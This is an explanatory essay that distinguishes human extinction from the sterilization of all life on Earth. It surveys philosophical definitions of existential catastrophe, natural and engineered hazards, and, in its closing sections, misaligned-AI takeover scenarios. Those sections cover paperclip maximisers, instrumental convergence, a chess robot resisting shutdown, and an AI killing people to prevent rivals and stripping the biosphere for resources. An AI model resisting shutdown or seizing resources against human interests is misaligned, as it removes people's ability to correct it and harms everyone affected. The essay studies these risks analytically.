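# Human extinction and sterilizing extinction: why risk assessment should tell them apart

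## What separates human extinction from the end of all life?

Human extinction is the death of every member of the species *Homo sapiens*. In human-only extinction, other life survives, possibly with little harm, and continues to evolve. In sterilizing extinction, no further life emerges on Earth, either because the catastrophe killed everything, down to the microbes deep in the crust, or because something keeps the planet unfit for life. "Sterilizing extinction" is not a standard term. The literature on the difference is small, and much of it consists of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

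### Two ways to lose every human

In one of those posts, *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, Robert Harling (2020) compared two imaginary catastrophes. In the first, someone releases a genetically engineered pathogen that kills 99 percent of humans and infects no other species. In the second, an asteroid 15 km across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, kills 99 percent of humans and every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kg. Harling assumed that humanity would almost certainly die out in both cases. Readers objected that 1 percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, more than lived in the Roman Empire, and that these survivors would have modern knowledge of farming and the supplies civilization left behind. Harling accepted the correction, but the comparison still works if we assume that each catastrophe kills all humans.

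Chimpanzees survive the pathogen. They shared an ancestor with humans only some millions of years ago, and they live in a world much like the one that produced humans. Re-evolution, the later appearance on Earth of another species able to build a technological civilization, therefore seems at least conceivable. The asteroid kills the chimpanzees too, since an adult weighs well over 25 kg, and evolution has to continue from small mammals, birds and whatever survives in the sea. Re-evolution may still be possible, since humans themselves descend from small mammals that survived the last such impact 66 million years ago, but it would presumably be less likely and take longer.

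All humans die in both cases, but a great future may still be possible if other life survives. By a great future, Harling meant expansion through the galaxy with enormous amounts of welfare, which humans or some other species from Earth might achieve. He complained that people who care about the future had been estimating the chance that humans die out and treating it as the chance that the future is lost. He also gave probabilities for the two cases, purely as speculation.

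How much this distinction matters depends on why one thinks human extinction is bad. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out with all its suffering and early death, from Being Extinct, the state of there being no more humans. Someone who objects only to Going Extinct has little reason to care what evolves afterwards. Someone who also objects to Being Extinct is usually concerned about losing everything of value that could happen over millions or billions of years, including in space. The standard illustration comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills 100 percent. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99 percent war. Parfit thought the difference between the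 two wars was far greater, because only the second would prevent all future people from existing.

Parfit's comparison ends with a war that kills all humans, but we can add a war that kills all other life too. If another species might have built a civilization after humans were gone, then some of the loss that Parfit attributed to the death of the last human occurs later, when the last creature whose descendants could have built one dies. How much occurs later depends on how likely such a species was to evolve and what it would have done with the world.

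Writers in this field usually weigh such losses by expected value, which they find by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion people who could live on Earth if humanity lasts another 10 million years. Anyone who counts those lives at full weight should value a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction at 500 million lives in expectation. This is why people who hold this view will spend heavily to prevent very improbable disasters. Others distrust it because the answer depends almost entirely on whether a person who never exists counts as a loss. The expected value of what remains after humans is the probability that something else shapes the future in their place, multiplied by the worth of the future it would make. Human-only extinction leaves some of this value, though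 it could be negative if the successor did more harm than good. Sterilizing extinction removes any that could have come from life on Earth.

### A ladder of outcomes

Harling's pathogen and asteroid are both near the mild end of a longer scale. Each row of the table describes a more thorough catastrophe than the row above it.

| What dies | What is left on Earth | Where another civilization could still come from |
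|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Every other species, great apes included | Another Earth species with a close starting point, or aliens |
| Humans and all large animals | Small animals, plants, microbes | Another Earth species with a more distant starting point, or aliens |
| All complex life | Microbes | An Earth species only if complex life evolves again in time, or aliens |
| Every cell | A dead, vacant planet | An Earth species only if life starts again from nothing, or aliens |
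| Every cell, on a planet that something then occupies so that life cannot return | The occupier | Aliens, or the occupier itself if it is an AI |
| Life on Earth and on every other planet that a spreading process reaches | The process | Places beyond its reach, or the process itself if it is an AI |

Evolutionary history, as dated in Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), gives a rough idea of how far apart the rows are. About 1.8 billion years passed between the first simple cells and cells with a nucleus, and another 1.4 billion before the first multicellular organisms. Evolution sped up at the start of the Cambrian period, about 542 million years ago, and the first human-like ancestors appeared about 2 million years ago. A catastrophe that kills only humans sets evolution back by a few million years. One that leaves only microbes sets it back by more than half a billion years,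 and by much more if multicellular life has to begin again.

Harling assumes that the Earth has about 600 million habitable years left. If complex life took roughly as long to evolve again as it did the first time, the death of all animals and plants would rule out another civilization, even if bacteria remained abundant. Earth's history is only one case, so it is weak evidence for how long these steps must take. Still, it shows that a catastrophe could close off the great future without sterilizing the planet.

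If all life on Earth died and nothing else occupied the planet, life could in principle appear again. It first appeared at least 3.5 billion years ago, when Earth was about a billion years old. New life would have to evolve all the way to a civilization in whatever time was left. If machines had covered the surface and were using up the material, even that remote chance would be gone. Strictly, then, the death of every cell is sterilizing extinction only if life never restarts, which such machines could ensure.

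Existing labels divide these outcomes in slightly different ways. Harling proposed "human existential threat" for an event that prevents humanity from reaching a great future, and "total existential threat" for one that prevents any intelligent life originating on Earth from doing so. He wondered whether "earth existential threat" would be a more accurate name for the second, since aliens might still succeed. Other writers on the forum sort risks by how far the destruction reaches. A human-bounded risk kills all humans but leaves at least some life on Earth. An Earth-bounded risk kills all life on Earth but nothing beyond it, and an unbounded risk also sterilizes the rest of the universe within its reach.

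Sterilizing extinction includes both the Earth-bounded and the unbounded kind. It does not exactly match Harling's total existential threat, which concerns prospects rather than survivors. The planet of bacteria that runs out of time has suffered a total existential catastrophe in his sense, but the risk that caused it was human-bounded. The human-bounded category is very wide, including both a pathogen that spares every chimpanzee and a disaster that spares only microbes.

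### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Researchers use "existential catastrophe" as the general term for the worst outcomes, including disasters that people survive, such as a permanent world dictatorship. Whether human-only extinction is an existential catastrophe depends on the definition.

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Read literally, that phrase includes any intelligent species that ever evolves on Earth, so human extinction would not count as annihilation if another intelligent species evolved later. Bostrom seems not to have meant this. In a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird quotes Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity*, which allows that another intelligent species might evolve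 to fill the vacancy but adds that its fate "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity." Aird also quotes Bostrom defining humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, because species boundaries do not track what people have reason to value. If humans changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people alive today, that would not necessarily be bad. These statements are consistent only if "Earth-originating intelligent life" means a single lineage, humans and whatever comes from them, but the phrase itself contains no such restriction.

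Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more clearly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." Ord thinks other beings matter too, but he singles out humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and so the only ones who can look at the world and decide to do what is best. He also counts as "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Chimpanzees' descendants would not qualify, however wise they became, because humans would have had no part in producing them. Human-only extinction is therefore an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, whatever happens next. The EA Forum's *Existential risk* page refers more loosely to the long-term potential "of life", and on that wording a planet that still has apes may not have lost everything that matters.

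In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) considers several definitions of existential catastrophe. She rejects "the extinction of the human species" because humanity must die out eventually, at the latest when the universe runs down, and because its replacement by equally intelligent and sentient beings need not be bad from an impartial standpoint. Her best definition in terms of extinction is the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life." She adds that this would still be a catastrophe if an alien civilization existed elsewhere, since the loss of value matters in absolute terms, not as a share of the cosmic total. She ultimately prefers to define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity, which also covers disasters short of extinction. "Humanity" here again stands for Earth-originating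 intelligent sentient life.

Vasco Grilo (2024), in a commentary that borrows the title of Greaves's paper, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, draws a conclusion from this that Greaves does not. If another intelligent and sentient species would probably evolve, the loss is not permanent, so human extinction is not an existential catastrophe. Grilo exempts extinction by a malevolent AI, which would keep control of the future for itself. The reasoning holds if one grants the "probably", but it depends almost entirely on that premise, which Grilo supports with a simple model of waiting times. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and William MacAskill called the chances of humanity re-evolving minuscule. Grilo replies that they overlooked the possibility that some other intelligent species could evolve.

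Greaves's point about aliens does not rebut Grilo's either. Aliens who never meet humans have the same future whether or not humans go extinct, so their existence doesn't offset any of the loss. But a species that evolves because humans are gone does offset part of it, even in absolute terms.

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) draws a different distinction, between terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, and final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving any successors. Torres criticizes a group of technologists and philosophers who say they oppose human extinction but would accept the end of the species once digital or engineered "posthumans" had replaced it.

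Final extinction is a much wider category than sterilizing extinction. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, also by Torres, lists among the supporters of final extinction both the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children so that the biosphere can recover, and the efilists, a fringe group who want all life to end because life involves suffering. The first group hopes for human-only extinction and the second for sterilization, but Torres's distinction does not separate them because it depends on what heirs humans leave behind, not on what other life survives.

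### Aird's dilemma

In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns attributes these disagreements to different views of what is valuable about humans. Aird, in a post for Convergence Analysis, presents the problem as a choice between two awkward definitions. He points out that beings capable of moral choice could arise independently of humans in at least three ways. Another species could evolve on Earth after humans die out, or after humans leave for good, or there could be intelligent life elsewhere.

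If an existential catastrophe is defined as the destruction of most of the potential for value in the universe, killing every human might not qualify. That would depend on whether other moral agents exist or will exist, and on what they would do with the part of the universe that humans might have settled. If it is instead defined as the destruction of the potential of humanity and its descendants, killing every human does qualify. But an existential catastrophe in this sense might not be very bad, and in theory might not be bad at all, if other agents made good use of the same resources. It might also be worse than it looks if they used those resources to do harm.

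Aird settles on humanity's potential, partly to stay consistent with established usage. He adds that this choice should make little practical difference to how strongly people value reducing existential risk, because it is so uncertain whether other moral agents will exist and whether their actions would be good or bad. This is reasonable for existential risk as a whole, but it is less helpful for ranking individual risks, since a pathogen that kills only humans and a disaster that kills all life could differ a good deal in what they leave possible.

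### Where a surviving AI falls

All of these definitions are harder to apply when the cause is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers and the rest of humanity want. Such an AI could kill every human and continue to exist.

An AI built on Earth would be intelligent and Earth-originating, so if it also counts as life, replacing humans with it would not annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life in Bostrom's sense. His definition would still cover most of the cases people fear, because it includes a clause about curtailed potential. A paperclip maximiser, the standard imaginary example of an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, would waste that potential completely. Under Ord's definition, the answer depends on whether the AI is a moral agent, since humans certainly gave rise to it. Greaves requires sentience as well as intelligence, but allows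 in a footnote that a takeover by an AI that feels nothing need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humans die out, provided that the AI goes on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

Torres's examples of successors include superintelligent AIs. Torres notes that some authors also require a successor to have a moral status comparable to that of humans. Without some such condition, a paperclip maximiser on a lifeless Earth would count as a successor, and humanity would not have undergone final extinction. On the ladder, that outcome is sterilizing extinction whether or not the AI counts as a successor.

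An AI could also kill every human, leave the forests and oceans alone, and stop any rival species from ever building a civilization. Harling assumed that an AI that wiped out humans would also wipe out any equally intelligent species that evolved later. Nearly the whole biosphere would survive, so this would be human-only extinction, and it would also be a total existential threat.

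## Which catastrophes could end all life on Earth?

An AI might choose which forms of life to spare. The other hazards in the literature on human extinction kill mostly by heat, radiation, hunger or infection, and physics and biology limit how much life each of these can reach. Humans are more exposed than much of the rest of life because they are large animals that live on the surface and depend on harvests.

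### Life that a ruined surface would not kill

Vidal, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Subsurface Life on Earth as a Key to Unlock Extraterrestrial Mysteries* that about 85 percent of the world's microbial biomass lives underground. *A global deep terrestrial biosphere core microbiome* estimates that this deep life makes up 10 to 20 percent of the mass of all living things and extends several kilometers down. Some of it gets its energy from chemical reactions between water and rock, in cracks whose water has been cut off from the surface for more than a billion years. Researchers found one such bacterium about 3 km down in a South African mine.

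Subsurface microbes tolerate temperatures from −15°C to 122°C. Vidal and colleagues note that many also live extremely slowly, with generations that can last hundreds or thousands of years. A disaster that darkened the surface for a decade would end before most of these cells divided once.

Some animals are hard to kill too. The usual example is the tardigrade, or water bear, typically less than a millimeter long. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) reports that tardigrades can survive a few minutes near absolute zero or at 150°C, decades at −20°C, the vacuum of space, the pressure at the bottom of the Mariana Trench, and about a thousand times the radiation dose that would kill a person. The 150°C figure comes from dried, dormant animals, so the microbes that live at up to 122°C are better evidence that something would survive in very hot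 water.

### Boiling the oceans

Sloan and colleagues asked what an event in space would have to do to kill every tardigrade on an Earth-like planet, and they took boiling the oceans as the threshold for sterilization. Water absorbs gamma rays so well that a burst strong enough to kill animals on the floor of a deep ocean would first boil the water above them. Dust that blocked the Sun would starve everything that depends on sunlight, but not the life around volcanic vents. Stripping away the atmosphere would take more energy than boiling the oceans.

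The oceans contain about 1.35 × 10²¹ kg of water. Warming one kilogram by one degree takes 4,184 joules, so warming all of it by 100 degrees takes about 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules. To deliver that much energy, an asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kg, or a diameter of about 120 km at a typical asteroid density. Only 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets are heavy enough. Sloan and colleagues put the rate of such impacts at no more than about 10⁻⁵ per billion years.

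A supernova, the explosion of a massive star, would have to happen within about 0.13 light-years of Earth to end all life here. The nearest star other than the Sun is more than 4 light-years away, and a supernova at that distance would warm the oceans by only a tenth of a degree. The nearest star system likely to produce one, IK Pegasi, is about 150 light-years away.

Gamma-ray bursts are more dangerous at a distance because they send out their energy in narrow beams. Sloan and colleagues calculate that a burst could boil the oceans from 45 light-years away if a beam hit Earth, and put the chance of this at 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per billion years. But the energy and beam width they state give a distance of at most about 16 light-years, which would make the event even rarer. They also consider a passing star throwing Earth out of its orbit, which would happen at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per billion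 years near the Sun. Life around volcanic vents might still survive for roughly a billion years in the dark.

They conclude that the chance of complete sterilization is below 10⁻⁷ per billion years, but their own limit for asteroids alone is 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. The higher limit is safer to use. It excludes the gradual brightening of the Sun, which will eventually sterilize the planet.

They could not determine whether an impact that boiled away part of the ocean would start a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapor traps heat and the heat evaporates more water. They estimate that this could cut the energy required about a hundredfold. If all of an asteroid's energy went into the water, a body about 25 km across would be enough, close in size to the one that killed the dinosaurs.

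Only part of an asteroid's energy would go into evaporating the oceans. Citron and Stewart (2022), in *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth*, simulated collisions with bodies 1,500 to 3,400 km across. Such a collision vaporizes rock, and the vapor forms an atmosphere around the planet at 1,500 kelvin or more, which boils the sea from above. Earlier studies had assumed that a quarter to a half of the impact energy evaporated water, so a body 350 to 450 km across could boil away the oceans. Citron and Stewart found that less of the energy ends up in the atmosphere, and extrapolated a threshold of about 740 km. Heat radiating into space would raise this threshold, while rapid heating of the air by the pool of molten rock could lower it to 200 km.

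Even an Earth without oceans might not be sterile. Citron and Stewart point out that microbes could survive underground, either in existing habitats or in ones buried by debris during the shaking. Only melting the whole surface and upper crust would guarantee sterilization, which they estimate would take an impactor 2,000 to 2,700 km across, roughly the size of Pluto. Some of their simulated 2,000 km impacts left more than half the surface unmelted. Bodies this large belong to the period when Earth was still forming. *Setting the stage* (2024) reviews research that casts doubt on whether even the later bombardment sterilized the young planet, so life that began more than 4 billion years ago may have continued without interruption.

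### Gamma-ray bursts and ordinary asteroids

The extreme cases above could end all life on Earth, but no impact or gamma-ray burst with a realistic chance of happening could. Lists of risks on the Effective Altruism Forum sometimes class gamma-ray bursts and large asteroids as threats to all life without making this distinction. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) also describes impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts as "potentially sterilizing Earth."

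The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago was 10 to 15 km across, so a 740 km body would have at least 100,000 times its volume. According to Sloan and colleagues, the impact wiped out about 75 percent of species, and the only land animals over 25 kg that survived were a few cold-blooded ones. Yet around 90 percent of bony fish species survived, and the deep ocean was largely unaffected.

A realistic gamma-ray burst would do roughly similar damage. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, divide the damage into stages. The gamma rays usually last from a second or two to about a minute, so they strike only one side of the planet, and a few meters of water stop nearly all of them. The worse damage comes later, because the rays split nitrogen molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the nitrogen oxides that form destroy ozone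 around the world. Harmful ultraviolet light then reaches the surface for up to a decade.

A gamma-ray burst that delivered 100 kilojoules per square meter would destroy about 90 percent of the ozone. Sade and colleagues cite a 50 percent chance that at least one burst this strong hits Earth in 500 million years. They expect it to cause a mass extinction comparable to the five largest in the fossil record. But water and soil also block ultraviolet light, so marine, burrowing and nocturnal animals would have a good chance of surviving. The outcome would be close to the loss of humans and all large land animals, but far short of the death of every cell.

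### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Astronomers can measure how often asteroids hit the Earth and stars explode, but Tegmark and Bostrom wanted an upper limit on the rate of catastrophes that also covered dangers no one has observed. These include a microscopic black hole that swallows the Earth and a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. The most extreme is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if some region dropped to a lower one, the change would spread outward at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

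Tegmark and Bostrom explain that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years doesn't show that such events are very rare. Nobody is left to observe a destroyed planet, so all observers find that their planet has survived, however often planets are destroyed. Our survival alone can't even rule out that a typical region of space is sterilized every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extraordinarily lucky.

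They therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on our survival. If black holes or strangelets often consumed planets, some of the other planets in the solar system should be gone, but all are still there. Astronomers have also seen intact planets pass in front of other stars, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay is harder to test this way because its effects travel as fast as light, so no one could see another region's destruction before their own.

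Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation to estimate the maximum rate of vacuum decay. If something destroys any given region of space at a constant average rate of once every τ years, the region's chance of surviving for a time *t* is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few regions survive long enough to form planets late, and most observers should live on planets that formed early. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this date and estimates of when habitable planets form, they concluded that τ is more than 1.1 billion years with 99.9 percent confidence, and more than 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence.

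This means at most roughly one sterilizing event per billion years, or a chance of at most about one in 10 million per century. The true rate could be far lower.

Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, correctly objected that the argument from Earth's age does not work for most catastrophes. An asteroid, for example, cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. If a danger begins only once a planet exists, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so the danger cannot be inferred from the formation date. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. The argument is stronger there because vacuum decay before Earth formed would have destroyed the region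 where it was going to form.

The bound does not cover most human-made dangers, including nuclear weapons, engineered microbes and nanotechnology. Tegmark and Bostrom extend it to particle accelerators because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. They assume that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, which gives an annual risk of at most one in a trillion. Kent replied that under sufficiently cautious assumptions the factor is only ten. He also disputed that one in a trillion is reassuringly small when the loss would include all future generations.

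### What else dies with the last human

Most of the hazards people worry about this century are much less destructive than these. Their place on the ladder depends on what else would have died by the time they had killed the last human.

Carl Shulman was one of the readers who pointed out that Harling's catastrophes would leave about 78 million people alive. He added that survivors of an asteroid impact could draw energy from the sea or from dead plants and animals, and produce some food without sunlight. Other large animals could do none of this, so an impact that killed the last human would already have killed many other species.

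Hazards differ in how closely human extinction is tied to the extinction of other large animals. In an impact, the two are correlated because only a very severe impact would kill all humans. If an impact did so, we should therefore expect it to harm other animals more than the average large impact would. An engineered pathogen could be extremely lethal to humans because of some detail of human biology, so its lethality to us would be almost no evidence about the fate of elephants or crows.

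Disease seldom drives species extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites a study which found that it contributed to 3.7 percent of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. He considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction. The risk from engineered pandemics is harder to judge. Some researchers call the risk of extinction from them extremely low, while Toby Ord puts the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30. If one did kill everyone, it would probably cause the mildest form of human-only extinction. Pathogens that attacked crops or other primates would do somewhat more damage.

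Nuclear war would harm other species mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years. One study that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, though another team predicts much less smoke. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. Cold severe enough to kill the last human survivors would probably also kill many large land animals. But the deaths of humans and other species would be less closely linked than in an asteroid impact, because the bombs themselves fall mostly on people.

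Nuclear weapons could not come close to sterilizing the planet. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the world total at about 12,500 warheads. Even on the generous assumption that each released as much energy as a megaton of TNT, together they would supply about one ten-millionth of the energy needed to boil the oceans.

Climate change also threatens other species, many of which would disappear before humans did. Ord and William MacAskill judge the direct risk of human extinction from it to be very low, although other researchers say the worst cases have received too little study. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions some extreme possibilities, including a model in which a type of low cloud breaks up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, adding 8°C of warming. Together with the warming from the carbon dioxide itself, this would bring the average surface temperature to roughly 30°C. That would be disastrous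 for many plants and animals, but microbes already live in far hotter places.

Volcanic eruptions that released huge amounts of lava probably played a significant part in three of the five largest mass extinctions, but complex life survived all of them.

### Machines and microbes that spread

A self-replicating hazard could reach further because it does not have to deliver all its energy at once. The classic example is "gray goo", a swarm of microscopic machines that turn living things into more machines. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was an early attempt to calculate what such machines could do. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment.

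Self-replicating machines that fed on living matter could consume the biosphere in roughly two hours if each copied itself in about 100 seconds and nothing else slowed them down. Freitas argues that heat would prevent this, because breaking down and rebuilding that much matter so quickly would release enough energy to burn or boil the machines' food. A swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months, which would give people time to detect it and respond. Freitas also thinks such machines are very unlikely to arise by accident because they would be so difficult to design.

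Rock protects deep life here as well. The machines would get carbon and energy from living things, and ordinary rock contains little of either. By Freitas's figures, natural radioactivity in the crust supplies less than a hundred-billionth of the power density the machines would need. He therefore describes the main danger as the loss of the surface biosphere. But he allows that machines might exploit some of the limited energy sources that underground bacteria use, and that solar-powered machines built from common minerals could cover the land.

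The likely result would be a planet with no complex life and some surviving microbes underground. Life could spread back to the surface if the machines broke down after running out of material to consume. But if they kept working and consumed whatever emerged, the outcome would be close to sterilizing extinction, even with microbes still alive below. A misaligned AI that built and directed such machines could keep them working.

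Mirror bacteria are a more recent worry. Many of life's molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium, which does not exist today, would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that such bacteria might evade the immune defenses of humans, animals and plants, as well as many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They estimated that creating one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try.

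The worst case that Adamala and colleagues could not rule out for mirror bacteria is lethal infection in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans." The accompanying technical report, as Hanks quotes it in *The Debrief*, adds that the loss of important species could cause severe ecological disruption. This would be much worse for the biosphere than a human pathogen. Many species could share the same weakness, so human extinction would probably come with many others. But the warning does not predict the death of all plants and animals, or of all ordinary microbes. The mirror bacteria would also be alive, and Adamala and colleagues expect them to evolve and diversify as they spread.

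Researchers still disagree about how likely any of this is. At a September 2025 workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), speakers noted that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing and that views on it varied. They raised basic questions, such as whether mirror organisms could survive in nature. Policy proposals have gone ahead anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments not to create mirror bacteria, followed by regulation. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advised the United States to start early on legislation and treaties because they take a long time.

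### Hazards on the ladder

Each row of the table assumes that the hazard has killed every human. The placements are judgments based on the evidence above, and those for nuclear war, climate change, nanotechnology and mirror bacteria are the least certain.

| Hazard | Probable rung | Would other species die too? | Could it sterilize Earth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Humans only | Few, unless the pathogen also infects them | No |
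| Nuclear war | Between humans only and all large animals | Many, if cold and hunger killed the last people | No |
| Climate change | Humans and many other species | Yes, many of them before humans | Not at the temperatures in current worst-case models |
| Asteroid 10 to 15 km across | Humans and all large land animals | Yes, in great numbers | Almost certainly not |
| Gamma-ray burst at a realistic distance | Humans and most large land animals | Yes, mainly on the surface | No |
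| Mirror bacteria | Between all large animals and all complex life | Yes, perhaps a substantial fraction of plants and animals | Probably not |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | All complex life | Yes, across the surface | Perhaps, if the machines stayed active |
| Impactor about 740 km across | All complex life | Yes | Perhaps, though deep microbes might survive |
| Impactor 2,000 to 2,700 km across | Every cell | Yes | Yes, if the whole surface melted |
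| Black hole or strangelet that consumes Earth | Every cell, and the planet itself | Yes | Yes |
| Vacuum decay | Life on Earth and everywhere else it reaches | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | Any rung from humans only to life on other planets | Depends on what the AI does | Yes, if it used up or occupied the planet |

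## Why would a paperclip maximiser consume the whole planet?

A misaligned AI could cause almost any level of damage in that table, depending on its goal and what it needed to achieve it. The usual argument for the worst levels uses the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people and whales because it has other uses for the planet they live on, even though it isn't hostile to either.

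Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used a paperclip maximiser to illustrate one way that well-meaning programmers could go wrong. A superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, might end up with making paperclips as its top goal. It would then turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a more exact definition: the AI scores a possible future by the number of paperclips in it times the seconds that each one lasts, and always picks the action that it expects to score highest. Another paperclip always adds to the score, so the AI can always use more steel.

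The story is an illustration rather than a forecast. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such an AI and the goal carries no emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The page credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant an AI that ends up with a different goal from the one its makers gave it, and one that looks arbitrary to them, such as filling space with tiny molecular squiggles. Many readers had instead taken the story as a warning about careless instructions. Arbital adds that people who warn of a "paperclip maximiser" usually mean any AI that pursues a goal out of line with human preferences and leaves a world as worthless to humans as one full of paperclips.

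### Five steps from paperclips to a dead planet

1. The AI has a goal that more matter and energy always serve.
2. The goal gives no weight to living things, so by the AI's own measure nothing is lost when they die.
3. The AI is able to take what it wants, and nobody can stop it.
4. The land, sunlight and matter that life needs are worth more to the AI than they cost it to take.
5. The AI therefore takes them, and life on Earth dies.

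Bostrom's paper already describes both the indifference and the power of such an AI. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence having a completely arbitrary goal, and he thought the first one might well have no rival and be able to bring about almost any outcome and stop anyone who interfered.

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any goal would lead an advanced AI to seek resources. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. In a 2008 talk, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. More space, time, energy and matter would help it pursue its goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom later used the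 term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because those means help with nearly any goal. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants more digits of pi would both need power stations.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gives three reasons why life in particular would die. Living things store energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other, and an AI could burn them as fuel. It could also take the sunlight they depend on by surrounding the Sun with collectors. Finally, people who had just built one superintelligence might build a rival, so the AI would have reason to get rid of them.

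These reasons support different outcomes. An AI worried only about rivals has a motive to kill people, or perhaps just to take away their computers, but no motive to kill other species. The argument for sterilizing extinction therefore depends on the AI's use of resources, and someone could accept that a misaligned AI would kill everyone but doubt that it would consume the planet.

### A model of an agent that does not care

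Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the reasoning into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state at any given time. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and its choices there depend on the resources it assigns to that region. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it scores the final state *s* of every region and adds up the scores:

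U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there. The question here is whether the agent would leave such a region alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a cheap lunch if it returns everything it borrows and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since making them takes energy, but they later generate more than was used. Suppose the region offers a cheap lunch, the agent has the spare resources to start it, and the proceeds would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region, because the region adds the same amount to the agent's total score whatever happens there, so a strategy that leaves it alone must score lower than one that uses the proceeds.

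An agent that cares a little about the region may still take its resources. If the region's fate could change the agent's score by at most Δ, the agent takes the resources whenever using them elsewhere would add more than Δ.

The theorem alone does not show that the agent would strip the planet, because an agent that put up one solar panel in the Sahara would satisfy it. The stronger conclusion requires treating each patch of ground as its own region and asking whether its resources would still improve the total after the agent had used all the others. For a paperclip maximiser, they would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a toy example in which the agent can burn bits of information for energy and use the energy to rewrite other bits. As long as there is enough unfinished work elsewhere, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it does not care about. If it does care about the region,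 it rewrites the bits there to suit its goals and burns those it cannot use. In both cases, inhabitants who wanted something else for the region would not get it.

The agent in the model maximizes a fixed score and in effect knows the consequences of everything it could do. It is also outside the world it acts on and can act on each region separately. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that these assumptions make the model unsuitable for predicting when a real, limited system would start to behave this way. They infer only that a sufficiently powerful system that came close to maximizing a score would strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

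### How much energy is at stake?

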